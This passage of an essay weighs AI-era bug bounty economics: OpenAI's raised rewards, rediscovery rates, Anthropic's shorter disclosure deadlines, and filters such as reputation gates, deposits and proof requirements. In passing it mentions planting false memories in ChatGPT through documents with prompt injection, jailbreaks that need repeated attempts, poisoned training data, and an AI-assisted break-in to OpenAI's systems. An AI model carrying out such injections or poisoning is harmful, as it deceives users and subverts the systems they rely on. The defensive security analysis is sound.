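OpenAI took the opposite course in November 2026. Its security bounty now pays up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one, Pogorelec reports. Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000. The $100,000 limit dates from March 2025, when OpenAI raised it from $20,000 (SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*). More important for most researchers, the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also promised to pay the difference on rewards from the previous 30 days.

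OpenAI now multiplies the base reward for a high-quality report. It values a reliable proof of concept because it isolates the flaw, shows when an attacker can exploit it and demonstrates the impact. Researchers therefore earn more for doing work that OpenAI's engineers would otherwise do. Regular contributors can earn larger bonuses through a five-tier loyalty scheme.

OpenAI's engineers also use the company's models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and test repairs, in a project called Defense Factory. This makes it more likely that an outsider's finding is already known and earns nothing. If the chance of that rises from 20% to 60%, the reward has to double to keep the researcher's expected payment the same. Part of the increase in rewards may only make up for this risk.

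OpenAI can probably afford to invite more reports because it has money for triage and its code is private. Anyone can run a scanner on curl's source code, but an outsider usually has to test OpenAI's live products. Outsiders can still use AI for this, as the Hacktron team did when it used Claude to get into OpenAI's systems.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Estimates of rediscovery varied widely even before AI tools became common. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated from a private collection of exploits that outsiders discover about 6% of the underlying flaws within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated 15% to 20% from records of flaws in browsers and other popular software. People who keep exploits secret probably choose flaws that are hard to find, which may explain some of the difference.

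Anthropic says its old disclosure policy assumed that others were unlikely to rediscover a flaw, but that it sees more rediscovery as models improve. When it finds flaws in other organisations' software, it tells the owners privately and publishes after a deadline. For reports it sends from January 1, 2027, it will therefore cut that deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of high or critical severity, and to 45 for the rest, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. Anthropic handles many such reports, so its impression is some evidence, but it is not a measured rate.

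The shorter deadline is also risky. Anthropic is still holding some reports of serious flaws that have passed the 90-day limit, so some owners will surely miss a 30-day deadline, and attackers will then be able to read about flaws that haven't been fixed.

Stenberg's experience supports Anthropic's position. He receives detailed duplicate reports because several people run the same tools, and he thinks others would probably have found the 45 problems that OSS Scanner reported. Whenever curl publishes a fix, researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes in nearby code.

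However, different tools don't always find the same flaws. In May 2026 Stenberg announced that Anthropic's Mythos model had found one vulnerability in curl. Other people then sent so many reports that a later release had 18, according to AISLE (2026), a company that promotes a rival tool. Rediscovery may therefore be common for easy flaws but rare for many of the others. All of this evidence comes from ordinary software, so we can infer little from it about how often two people would notice the same poisoned data or strange model behaviour.

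### What an early report is worth now

An early report protects the owner only until the owner would have learned of the flaw anyway. In the earlier invented example, an attack would cause $400,000 of harm, and the reward and triage cost $11,000. The table uses different values for the yearly chance of an attack and the time the report saves.

| Yearly chance of an attack | Time saved | Expected loss avoided | Balance |
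|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | $40,000 | +$29,000 |
| 30% | 1 year | $120,000 | +$109,000 |
| 30% | 1 month | $11,700 | +$700 |
| 30% | 1 week | $2,700 | −$8,300 |

AI makes an early report of a flaw more valuable by helping attackers find the same flaw, but less valuable by helping the owner and other honest researchers find it. A company has little reason to pay for a report of a flaw that its own models would catch a week later. A report of poisoned training data may be worth much more, because the owner might not otherwise discover the poisoning for years.

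The calculation also assumes that the owner repairs the flaw at once. An early report does little good if it waits in a queue. HackerOne said the Internet Bug Bounty stopped accepting reports in March 2026 because the balance between findings and the capacity to repair them had shifted in open-source software. The Node.js project then stopped paying rewards because it had lost its funding (Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). For such projects, money for repairs would probably prevent more harm than money for further reports.

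### Filters and the people they exclude

Reputation gates restrict people who have no record of good reports. On GitHub's public bounty, researchers below a certain HackerOne score can send only a limited number of reports, and newcomers get up to four. According to LWN, Stenberg had already found that people he banned could return the next day with a new account. Spammers can get around GitHub's limit the same way, while honest beginners are more likely to respect it. The security engineer who did well at DEF CON succeeded only after the judges had rejected his first prompts, so a limit of four attempts might have stopped him.

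With a deposit, the researcher would pay a fee and get it back if the report was valid. If the deposit was $50 and the reward $500, someone with a 1% chance of being right would lose $44.50 per report on average, while someone with a 30% chance would gain $115. Stenberg decided against charging because handling international payments and refunds would add work and the charge would deter some people with real findings. Deposits would be especially unfair for reports about model behaviour, where the outcome often depends on how the company interprets its own rules. Rehberger's first report about false memories in ChatGPT was accurate, but OpenAI closed it as a safety issue, so he could have lost a deposit.

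Many programmes now require proof. Since May 2026, GitHub has asked for a working proof of concept that demonstrates real harm. The software company Nextcloud, which has suspended its rewards, accepts only reports that people have checked themselves and can support with screenshots, according to Heise's *Due to AI*. Stenberg says a good demonstration now takes "a prompt or two". Such proof still saves reviewers time, because they can run it.

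This requirement suits a crash in a software library much better than a bias spread across hundreds of answers. GitHub also generally treats a prompt injection as the user's responsibility if the user chose to give an AI tool the hostile material. Many of the false memories Rehberger planted in ChatGPT began that way, when someone asked it about a document. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is more open to such findings.

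Companies can also use AI to triage reports. Google, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and OpenAI have provided $12.5 million, partly for AI tools that help open-source maintainers sort reports, according to a summary on daily.dev. But Stenberg finds that AI models are still bad at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs and at judging severity. A model that compares new reports with old ones might also reject a finding because it is unlike any earlier report.

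Automation is more useful for repeating tests. An unreliable jailbreak may take dozens of attempts to work, and a script can make them cheaply. A company could run every newcomer's prompts that many times and send any that work to a human reviewer, so that an unknown researcher with an odd finding gets a fair hearing. This wouldn't help someone who suspects poisoned training data but has no prompt that reveals it.
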